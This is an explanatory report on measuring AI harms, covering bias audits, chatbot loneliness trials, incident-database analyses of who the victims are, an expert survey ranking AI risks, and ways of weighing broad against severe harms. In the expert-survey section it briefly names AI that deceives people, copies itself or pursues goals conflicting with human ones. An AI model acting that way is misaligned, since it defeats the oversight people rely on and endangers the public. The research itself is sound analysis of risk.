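### Risk scores for student grants

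An audit can look for unequal treatment even without data on each person's ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency scored students who received a grant for living away from home, to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents received higher scores. The agency calculated the scores with simple rules, so whether the system counts as AI depends on the definition, as with Robodebt.

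In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters based only on the characteristics used to calculate their risk scores. The agency had rated 50% of students in the worst-affected cluster as high risk, compared with 3% in the least-affected one. The researchers estimated from national statistics that 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% in the second.

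The bias had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege and colleagues could not check how accurate the scores were for most students, because the agency had established the facts only for the 3,179 its staff had reviewed.

### Randomized trials of chatbot use

Chatbots may also affect people in ways they don't notice. Someone who becomes slightly lonelier over a year while using a chatbot can't know how lonely they would have been without it. A randomized trial provides a comparison by assigning similar people to different conditions.

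Researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. As Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe, there were nine conditions: text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, each combined with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation. The estimated effects, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, were small:

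| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal compared with open-ended topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

An engaging voice had no clear benefit for the fourth outcome, socializing with other people. Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparison, because people with a voice chatbot talked for longer, so time spent was partly a result of the condition.

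People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The longer break increased in-person contact and reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and broader well-being did not clearly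 change.

Some participants wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and all had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who rely on it heavily may be missing from the sample. A fifth of the participants dropped out before the end, and more of these were from the one-day group. The effect was also no larger for people who used AI for more hours a day, which gives little reason to think that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial is causal.

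### From an effect to a number of people

For a decision such as hiring, the basic calculation is:

additional bad outcomes = number of decisions about the group × increase in the rate of bad outcomes

The analyst also needs evidence that organizations use the tested system for those decisions. Bommasani and colleagues had all three, so they could estimate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have received a recommendation. But they can't identify those applications, so no individual victim can be named in a news story or an incident database.

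Tests of models usually measure only the effect, not how many decisions a model has made or whether it was deployed, because vendors and employers keep that information private. If employers had used GPT-3.5 with the same instructions to screen a million Black applicants, its 2.12-point gap would have meant about 21,200 fewer callbacks than for the same number of equally qualified White applicants. The model with a 3.01-point gap in the other direction would have given Black applicants 30,100 more. Without knowing which model employers use, an analyst can't say which group is worse off.

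A net count would also subtract the bias of the people the software replaces. In an earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies, White-sounding names had a 1.6-point advantage in callbacks. GPT-3.5 would add only about half a point to that gap, or 5,200 callbacks per million applicants.

The count also depends on whether the analyst looks at automatic identification or enrollment. The hospital data in Obermeyer and colleagues' study covered about 100,000 patient-years (one patient followed for one year). The top 3% by risk score, or about 3,000, were identified automatically, so raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% would give Black patients roughly 860 more identifications. But only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the risk score would have raised the Black share of enrollment from 19.2% to 26.9%, or by about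 100 places. In both calculations, the same number of healthier patients would lose a place, so the harm is giving help to people who needed it less.

The audit examined only one product, so its figures should not be scaled up to the 200 million Americans whom the industry says this whole class of tools assesses each year. In the Dutch case, the more than 350,000 students whom the agency scored were all exposed to the system, but far fewer may have faced an unjustified investigation.

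Turning an average effect on well-being into a count of people harmed requires a cutoff, and the count depends on where it is set. Suppose the loneliest 10% of users count as severely lonely, loneliness follows a bell curve, and giving up AI lowers everyone's loneliness score by 0.10 standard deviations. The severely lonely share would then fall to about 8.4%, or about 16,000 fewer people per million users. If the cutoff were the loneliest 1%, the same trial result would mean only about 2,400 fewer per million.

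## Who bears the recorded harms

Audits compare groups within a single system. Incident databases cover many more systems, and researchers have used them to find out who the victims of AI are. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) found that most incidents harm the people who use the system, while Li and colleagues found that most harm other people. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up three questions: whether the victim used the system, whether he or she could have avoided it, and whether he or she belongs to a disadvantaged group. The answers can come in almost any combination:

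| Victim | Used the system? | Could have avoided it? | Disadvantaged group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who dies with driver assistance switched on | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Employee whose manager insists on a faulty AI tool | Yes | Only by leaving the job | Not necessarily |
| Applicant whom hiring software rejects | Arguably not | Only by not applying | Sometimes |
| Girl whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her | No | No | Yes, as a child |
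| Film star whose face appears in a scam advertisement | No | No | No |

### Users, the public and vulnerable people

For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka read the descriptions of all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025 and labeled the victims by hand. Three of their eight labels cover most of the cases:

- *Users* came to harm while directly using AI software or hardware.
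- *The public* came to harm in ordinary civic life, which nobody can opt out of, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital. Scam victims also belong here.
- *Vulnerable individuals* came to harm because of a protected characteristic. The examples include poor people whom a system affects more than others and elderly people whom scammers target.

A fourth label, *participants*, is for people who encounter AI because of something else they are doing, such as applying for a job or shopping. The remaining labels are for prominent people, employees, organizations and nature.

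The public was among the victims in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. The figures total 108% because one incident can have several labels. If an AI system harms a pupil at school, for example, the pupil counts as vulnerable for being a child and as a member of the public because children have to go to school. The order of the figures means little because each label is based on a different one of the three questions.

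The labels also describe incidents, not individual people. When a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies, the victims included users of every background as well as members of minorities who had never used it. An incident labeled both "user" and "vulnerable" may therefore involve no vulnerable users, so readers can't tell from these percentages how many of the harmed users were vulnerable.

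### Who responds to the harm

Richards and colleagues also looked at what happened after the incidents. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged some news reports as "responses", a term meant for official public statements by the system's developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but only five of the reports contained such a statement. Others quoted a spokesperson, who often blamed a user or a supplier, or described what victims, parents and lawmakers had done.

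Incidents were not more likely to have a response when the responsible company was easy to identify:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One organization built and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

About 80% of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes. The best-documented incident took place in 2023 at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated. Parents organized meetings, the police investigated but recovered no images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilized partly because the victims had nobody to hold responsible.

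The type of victim may also affect the response to a harm. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users, the company published a blog post. When a later incident harmed an organization, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. Wrongful arrests and other harms from government systems drew few responses, although Detroit's police changed their facial-recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

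This evidence is thin. The percentages for incidents with a response are based on only about 16 and 14 cases, and the comparison between individuals and organizations is based on even fewer. Because the tagging began in 2023, recent deepfakes were probably more likely to be tagged than older car crashes. An untagged incident may also have had a response that no editor recorded.

### Why two studies disagree about users

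Li and colleagues coded their 499 generative AI incidents by hand. They separated people who "directly and intentionally" interact with a system from everyone else, including third parties, communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole. The overwhelming majority of incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. In 178 cases the harm was to autonomy, mostly through impersonation and the loss of rights over a person's work or likeness. In all but one of these cases, the victim was a person or organization other than the user.

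Malicious use was the most common failure and occurred in 198 incidents (40%). Problems with how developers collected and used data were next, with 86 incidents, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as replacing human artists, with 80. The failure that most often harmed users was hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact.

In malicious use, the user is normally the offender, so the victim is nearly always someone else. If a large share of recorded cases involve deliberate misuse, then a large share of the victims will almost certainly be non-users.

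Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues, who had language models classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. In that study, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Both studies found that harm to autonomy was the most common type.

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between generative and older AI, and there is good evidence that technology matters. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) studied incidents from 2019 to 2023 that involved speech generators, and also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user. Within Li and colleagues' own data, hallucination was prevalent in systems that produce text, but malicious use was the most common failure in systems that produce images, video or audio.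 The same two people coded all these cases under the same rules, so a change of method can't explain the contrast.

Richards and colleagues, whose work covers older and newer AI, found a similar pattern. When a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, 76% of incidents harmed users, typically in Tesla crashes or through social media feeds. Deepfakes, by contrast, mostly harmed people who had not made them.

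But technology probably can't explain the whole gap. Users were among the victims in 35% of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues labeled, or about 337. Even if all 639 of Velázquez and colleagues' incidents were among those 962 and included all 337, only 53% of the 639 would have harmed users, which is not a vast majority. The studies must also differ in whom they count as a user or in how accurately they classified the cases.

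Definitions could easily make that much difference. If a store's facial-recognition system mistakes a shopper for a thief, Richards and colleagues call the shopper a participant, but another researcher might say that the shopper interacted directly with the system. Definitions of a deployer also vary. In the AIID's current guide, Atherton and McGregor include anyone who "intentionally used the system", which could cover a driver or a fraudster. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, which does not count private users as deployers.

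Li and colleagues' rules also tend to raise the share of recorded harms that fall on non-users. Because they assumed the worst case when reports were unclear, a fake video of a politician could count as harm to society even if it fooled nobody. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe, and judged severity partly by the size of the affected group. If an incident harmed a user, a community and society, they could therefore leave out the harm to the user. They don't report how often this happened.

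Automated classification is a weaker explanation. Human annotators can also find many harmed users. The experts who annotated AIAAIC incidents for Vei and colleagues recorded 29 harms to users' autonomy, more than for any other group. Recent models can also follow written rules well. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (kappa = 0.92). However, they classified the victim as an individual, a group, an organization, society or nature, and did not judge whether the victim had used the system. The result is also weak evidence about the models available in 2024.

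Settling this would require people and a language model to code the same incidents under both sets of definitions. Li and colleagues have published their coded data and rules, so other researchers could start with those. For now, new technology most likely explains much of the difference in malicious use, and the differing definitions a good part of the disagreement about users.

Malicious use now accounts for a similar share of incidents in the databases as a whole as in Li and colleagues' sample. It makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected up to September 2026, even though many of those incidents involve older kinds of AI.

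### Victims by race, sex, age and income

Vei and colleagues' data show which groups the AIAAIC annotators linked to each type of harm:

| Type of harm | Annotations by group |
|---|---|
| Human rights and civil liberties | Vulnerable groups 40, users 39 |
| Autonomy | Users 29, artists and content creators 15, workers 5 |
| Physical | Vulnerable groups 22, users 14 |
| Societal and cultural | General public 29 |
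| Reputational | Vulnerable groups 19 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that users and vulnerable groups bear a disproportionate number of AI harms. The table supports only a weaker claim, that these groups appear most often in the annotations. The number of annotations can differ from the number of actual harms because several experts could annotate the same incident and could mark a harm as potential. Calling a group's share disproportionate also requires comparing it with the group's size or its use of AI, which the data don't include. Nearly everyone is sometimes a user, so a high count for users is unsurprising.

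Other studies break down the AIID by personal characteristics. *AI for All* (2024) linked 189 of 551 incidents (34%) to diversity and inclusion. Race was the most common characteristic, followed by gender, with 60 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page reports a similar order for incidents in which a system treated a protected group differently:

| Basis of different treatment | Incidents |
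|---|---|
| Race | 43 |
| Sex | 21 |
| National origin, citizenship or immigration status | 12 |
| Disability | 11 |
| Religion | 11 |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 |
| Financial means | 9 |
| Age | 8 |
| Geography | 8 |

In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to identify 1,513 harmed people or groups in 1,200 AIID incidents. They found that age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. In CSET's counts, by contrast, race appears more than five times as often as age.

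The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. CSET counted cases in which a system treated people differently because of a characteristic, whereas Bogucka and colleagues recorded the characteristics of anyone harmed. A 14-year-old depicted in a sexual deepfake is a young victim, but the image generator did not treat her differently because of her age. Counts of discrimination therefore leave out much of the harm to children. The collections also cover different incidents, and deepfakes have become far more common in recent years.

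Bogucka and colleagues also looked at combinations of characteristics. They report that harm was up to three times greater for adolescent girls, lower-class people of color and upper-class political elites. An analysis of race and gender alone would miss adolescent girls as a group because it ignores age. Upper-class political elites are frequent targets of deepfakes and reporters follow them closely, although they are not disadvantaged in any ordinary sense.

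Evidence on income and country is much scarcer. CSET's nine incidents involving financial means and eight involving geography are too few to compare rich victims with poor ones, or one region with another. News reports often leave out a victim's income, and the databases have no standard field for it. Sidhu and colleagues have proposed an incident report form on which people would state whether the harm affected users or non-users, but researchers would need further details to compare victims by income.

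### Why a group's share of incidents means little

Suppose that a database has 100 incidents in which facial recognition misidentified someone, 60 of them involving group A and 40 involving group B. Group A seems to be at greater risk. But recorded harms also depend on exposure and on the share of cases recorded. With *n* for recorded cases, *E* for exposure (here, the number of searches) and *p* for that share, the relative risk is:

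risk for A ÷ risk for B = (*n*_A ÷ *n*_B) × (*E*_B ÷ *E*_A) × (*p*_B ÷ *p*_A)

The same 100 incidents are consistent with very different risks:

| Group A's share of searches | Chance that a case is recorded | Risk for A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equal for both groups | Equal |
| 30% | Equal for both groups | 3.5 times as high |
| 30% | Twice as high for A | 1.75 times as high |
| 30% | Four times as high for A | About 12% lower |

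In the last row, the group with most of the recorded cases has a lower risk per search. None of this makes group A's cases less serious. If the police search for group A more often than they should, the extra exposure is a concern even when the risk per search is equal.

A database can record some harms more than others for reasons unrelated to the victims. The AIID had seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one, an innocent Black man spent nearly a year in custody in Chicago. Richards and colleagues note that a small team of the database's editors submitted many of these reports. If the editors had investigated another product that year, the mix of recorded victims would have been different.

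Press attention also affects which harms get recorded, since reporters will probably cover a fake video of a senator but not one of a shop worker. A low count for a poor or remote group is therefore weak evidence that the group is safe. The hiring and health care audits are better evidence of unequal treatment because they include the people the software treated well, so they provide a rate for each group.

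### When benefits and harms fall on different people

Li and colleagues argue that generative AI mainly benefits its users, who gain productivity at little risk, while most of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. This weakens customer pressure, a common form of accountability. A driver who buys a dangerous car has a reason to stop using it and can complain to the manufacturer, but the subject of a deepfake is not a customer of the company that made the tool. Artists whose work developers used without permission have had to sue. Li and colleagues conclude that outside regulators may have to require or reward protections for non-users. They compare the problem to data privacy, where companies gain from collecting data and other people bear most of the risk.

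The argument is strongest for malicious use, where a fraudster gains what the victim loses. Identifying the toolmaker may not help the victim much. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without involving the original developer.

Companies' risk warnings also suggest that the people harmed have little influence. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings, and for 951 of them the company had warned investors about that type of risk, either before or after the incident. In 365 of these, the company named only itself as a victim, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. This is unsurprising, since companies write the filings for investors.

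Incident databases record no benefits, so they can't show who gains or loses overall. Non-users sometimes benefit too. If Waymo's crash figures are right, for example, its cars make pedestrians safer. Many people also use one AI system and are harmed by another, such as a retiree who enjoys a chatbot but loses money to a voice-cloning scam.

Users may also suffer more harm than the databases suggest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that slow harms such as dependence, isolation and weaker critical thinking rarely reach the databases and may fall mainly on users. News reports tend to cover deepfakes and scams, where the victim is usually someone other than the user. Most of the Reddit posts described harm to the writer, who was often the user. Neither source can show what share of all AI harm falls on users.

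## How experts rank the same risks

Incident databases miss many slow harms and are a poor guide to harm that hasn't happened yet, but experts can judge both. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to September 2030, and the resulting ranking differs considerably from a ranking by recorded incidents.

### Three rounds of ratings

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October they saw how everyone had answered, read the unsigned comments and could change their ratings. They did the same in November. The form carried over each person's earlier answers, so a rating stayed the same unless the expert changed it. Of the experts who took part, 214 finished all three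 rounds.

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants by emailing people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, using professional networks and posting a self-nomination form. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited by email or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff from the Korean and UK AI safety institutes.

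The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from discrimination and scams to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. While 163 people claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, only 34 did in environmental harm.

The panel's version of the MIT tracker's severity scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm. For each risk, each expert spread 100 points across the five levels. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied.

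The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The five most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
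|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI that can deceive people, help design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

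The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, so a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, with negligible harm otherwise, scores 1.4, which is lower than the 2 for a 100% chance of serious injuries but no deaths.

If the list were ranked by the chance of catastrophe, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) would both move above false information.

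Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If all 18 had exactly that chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the risks overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance of catastrophe, and they warn against inferring from these figures that it is high.

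With mitigations, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The experts were given only a short description of mitigations, so they may have imagined quite different policies. One expert, for example, suggested that developers could ease competitive pressure by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it.

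### What counts as a catastrophe

The study sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at, for example, "more than 1 million human deaths or more than USD $100B loss". Intangible harm on a civilizational scale also counts, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

AI has not reached the threshold of a million deaths, but some experts thought it had already passed the financial threshold. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams exceed "$20b per year", which adds up to $100 billion over five years. The FBI's complaint files record only $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, but they leave out most victims and most countries. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good overall.

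The question asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. An expert who added up scam losses around the world could therefore give catastrophe a high probability without expecting anything most people would call a catastrophe.

Intangible harm is even harder to check. An expert considering false information might have imagined a society in which people can no longer tell what is true. There is no agreed way to measure that, so two experts looking at the same country in 2030 could disagree about whether it had happened.

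Saeri and colleagues did not record which kind of harm each expert had in mind, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The much higher threshold explains some of the difference, but the participants also differed.

The lower levels cause a different problem, because one death or $1 million in losses is enough for level 3. One expert noted that 200 graphic designers each losing a $50,000 salary for a year would exceed that amount. Another gave no points to minor harm because people had already died by suicide after using chatbots. For experts who applied the scale this literally, almost every established AI harm starts at level 3, and the ranking depends mostly on how much worse they think each could get.

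### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organizations are to each risk, from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning those whom AI affects indirectly, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that provide computing power and data mostly had a median of 2. Among 14 sectors of the economy, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

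These ratings don't show whether AI harms users more than other people, because both groups scored high and "users" includes organizations. If a bank uses a biased credit-scoring tool, the bank is the user and the rejected borrower is an affected stakeholder. One expert objected that the borrower is much more vulnerable than the bank.

Experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders mostly received medians of 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers won't do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down to make its systems safer carries the burden while everyone else shares the benefit.

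Not everyone agreed that regulators should be held responsible. One expert said that blaming them for fraud is like blaming judges for crimes. In this view, regulators should make others address the risk, not address it themselves. More data can't resolve this dispute because it is about people's obligations to each other.

### The expert order beside the incident order

The 24 risks fall into the same seven domains that MIT's tracker uses for incidents, which allows a rough comparison. The incident figures below come from the June 2026 export and cover each whole domain, not just the risk in the first column.

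| Experts' top five | Domain | Domain's share of incidents | Domain's rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 21% | 2nd |
| Competitive dynamics | Socioeconomic and environmental | 2% | 7th |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious actors | 38% | 1st |
| Power centralization | Socioeconomic and environmental | 2% | 7th |
| False information | Misinformation | 13% | 4th |

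Two of the experts' top five risks come from the domain with the fewest incidents. None come from discrimination and toxicity, which ranks third by number of incidents.

The apparent agreement about malicious actors is misleading. Much of the growth in that domain comes from scams and disinformation, but the experts were rating malware, autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Fraud, a separate risk on their list, did not make the top five. Similarly, the 21% for system safety includes ordinary software that doesn't work reliably.

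One reason for the difference is that the experts were forecasting, while incident records cover only what has already happened. Those records can't show before 2030 that the experts were wrong to expect a catastrophe. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was not saying these things would definitely happen, only that experts thought they deserved attention.

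The experts were also rating severity, which can stay the same while the number of cases rises. Suppose 2,000 people lose $1,000 each to a new scam in one period, and 90,000 people do in the next. There are 45 times as many victims, but total losses of $2 million and $90 million are both level 3 on the severity scale.

Some of the highest-rated risks also produce no event of their own for a database editor to record. Slattery described competitive dynamics to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushes out an unsafe chatbot and a user dies, a database will have an entry about the chatbot but not about the competition behind it. One expert counted such a death under competitive dynamics, arguing that competition pushes companies to keep users talking. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating, reasoning that its effects belong under other risks. The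 panel had no common rule for this, so some harms may count twice and others only once.

Environmental harm shows the same gap. An earlier version of MIT's tracker listed only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, yet the experts gave this risk a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. One of them pointed to the energy and resources that data centers use, a harm that builds up every day without a newsworthy accident.

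### How much the panel matters

Asking the same people a different question was enough to change the order. All the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
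| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this ranking but 20th by severity. The experts also agreed little, since nearly three-quarters of them left out even the most popular choice.

The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably care about it more than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack.

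If all the experts exaggerated equally, the percentages would be too high but the order might still be right. The bigger problem for the order is that different experts rated each risk. Those who rated environmental harm may be unusually worried about the environment, and those who rated fraud may be more alarmist about their own subject, or less. Nobody can separate these differences between raters from differences between the risks.

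The panel was also 68% male, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. The researchers chose panelists for their work on AI risk, not for experience of being harmed. A panel of welfare lawyers, fraud investigators and people who had lost benefits might well rank wrongful decisions and scams higher, but no one appears to have asked such a group the same questions.

### What 960 Americans noticed

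The public notices different problems. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), 960 Americans recruited online considered everyday situations involving a fictional chatbot. In one, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The researchers based the 24 scenarios on publicly reported incidents to illustrate 12 ways generative AI fails, and eight experts checked which failure each scenario showed.

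Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as how developers collect and use data. Yet problems with data collection and use were the second most common failure in the same research group's 2025 study of 499 incidents.

The survey was not designed to rank harms by severity, so it doesn't provide a public version of the experts' list. It also left out AI's demand for resources because that rarely shows up in a single conversation. This largely excluded environmental harm, one of the five risks the experts thought mitigations would not bring below 10%.

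The participants and the expert panel differed most clearly on who should be responsible for addressing the risks. Many participants wanted users and the public to help, along with government and industry, but the experts gave affected stakeholders at most a moderate share of responsibility. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which US adults generally assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. The experts placed the companies that develop general-purpose AI at or near the top for almost every risk.

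## Whether to put breadth or severity first

People who agree on every fact about AI harms could still rank them differently, because they may disagree about how many small losses outweigh one large loss. The three invented cases above are a million wrongful $50 charges (A), 2,000 poor people who each lose $10,000 in benefits (B) and ten deaths from wrong medical advice (C). Ranking them by burden requires putting a charge, a lost benefit and a death on the same scale.

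### Weighing the cases in years of healthy life

Health economists often use years of healthy life as that scale. Suppose a death counts as 40 lost years, a lost benefit as 0.1 (about five weeks) and a wrongful charge as 0.0001 (about 53 minutes). The last column counts a wrongful charge as 0.001 instead (just under nine hours).

| Case | People harmed | Years lost per person | Total years | Total if a charge costs 0.001 |
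|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful charges | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B: lost benefits | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 200 |
| C: deaths | 10 | 40 | 400 | 400 |

Case A moves from last place to first as the weight given to each charge increases. It passes B when a charge is counted as more than an hour and three-quarters of healthy life lost, and passes C above three and a half hours. The ranking also depends on the other weights. If the ten people who died had only ten healthy years left each, C would fall to 100 healthy years lost and B would come first.

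A common measure, the disability-adjusted life year, works like this:

years lost = deaths × remaining years of life + cases × weight × duration in years

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Half a year of distress with a weight of 0.2 gives the 0.1 in case B. For case A, a weight of 0.05 gives about 0.0001 if the customer is upset for 18 hours and about 0.001 if the customer is upset for a week, and that difference alone reverses the ranking.

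Researchers get the weights by asking people to compare states of health. There are several ways to do it:

- *Time trade-off:* how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition? An answer of eight gives a weight of 0.2.
- *Standard gamble:* what risk of immediate death would you accept for a cure?
- *Person trade-off:* how many people would doctors have to cure of the condition to do as much good as saving one life?
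- *Paired comparison:* which of these two people is healthier? The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illnesses worldwide, turns many such answers into a scale.

Unlike the ordinal severity scores for incidents, these weights have fixed units, so they can be meaningfully added if they are right. But the surveys cover illness and injury, and there is no standard weight for a wrongful charge or a lost benefit. The person trade-off also assumes that some number of cures equals a life, so a respondent who thinks no number of cured headaches would be enough cannot answer the question.

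Healthy-life measures also leave out harms that don't make anyone ill. A woman who never learns that a sexual deepfake of her exists loses no healthy time, but the person who made it has violated her privacy and dignity. A family that the state falsely accuses of fraud suffers an injustice as well as stress. If other people then stop trusting the welfare office, that loss doesn't appear in any victim's health either. An analyst could raise the weights to cover these harms, but that would be a moral judgment rather than a measurement of health.

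### Adding up every loss

The simplest way to use the totals is to prevent the largest one. Utilitarianism is the best-known theory that supports this, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. Everyone's well-being matters equally.
2. Preventing a harm to *N* people is therefore *N* times as important as preventing the same harm to one.
3. Large and small harms fit on one scale.
4. So one should prevent the largest total harm.

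The main objection is that a trivial harm can then outweigh a terrible one if it affects enough people. The philosopher Hart points out that this is true even of a fleeting itch. With the lower weight, four million wrongful charges are exactly as bad as ten deaths, and one more charge would put case A first.

Defenders can reply that societies already accept such trades. Public health systems treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and few people protest. Individuals also take small risks of death for small conveniences, as when they drive to a store.

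Even someone who cares about each person separately can have a reason to add up harms across people. Suppose 50 million people face the same two risks. Each has a one in 50 chance of a wrongful $50 charge from an AI billing system, an average loss of $1, and a one in five million chance of dying from an AI system's medical advice. Anyone who wouldn't pay as much as $1 to remove the risk of death would want a regulator to fix the billing system first. This argument works only before anyone knows who the victims are, and only if everyone would make the same choice.

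### Denying that losses add up

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected the adding itself. He imagined owning a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the drug were David's, he could use it to save himself without wronging the five.
2. Whatever David may do for himself, somebody else may do for him, unless that person has a special obligation to the others.
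3. So an outsider who owns the drug has no general duty to save the five.

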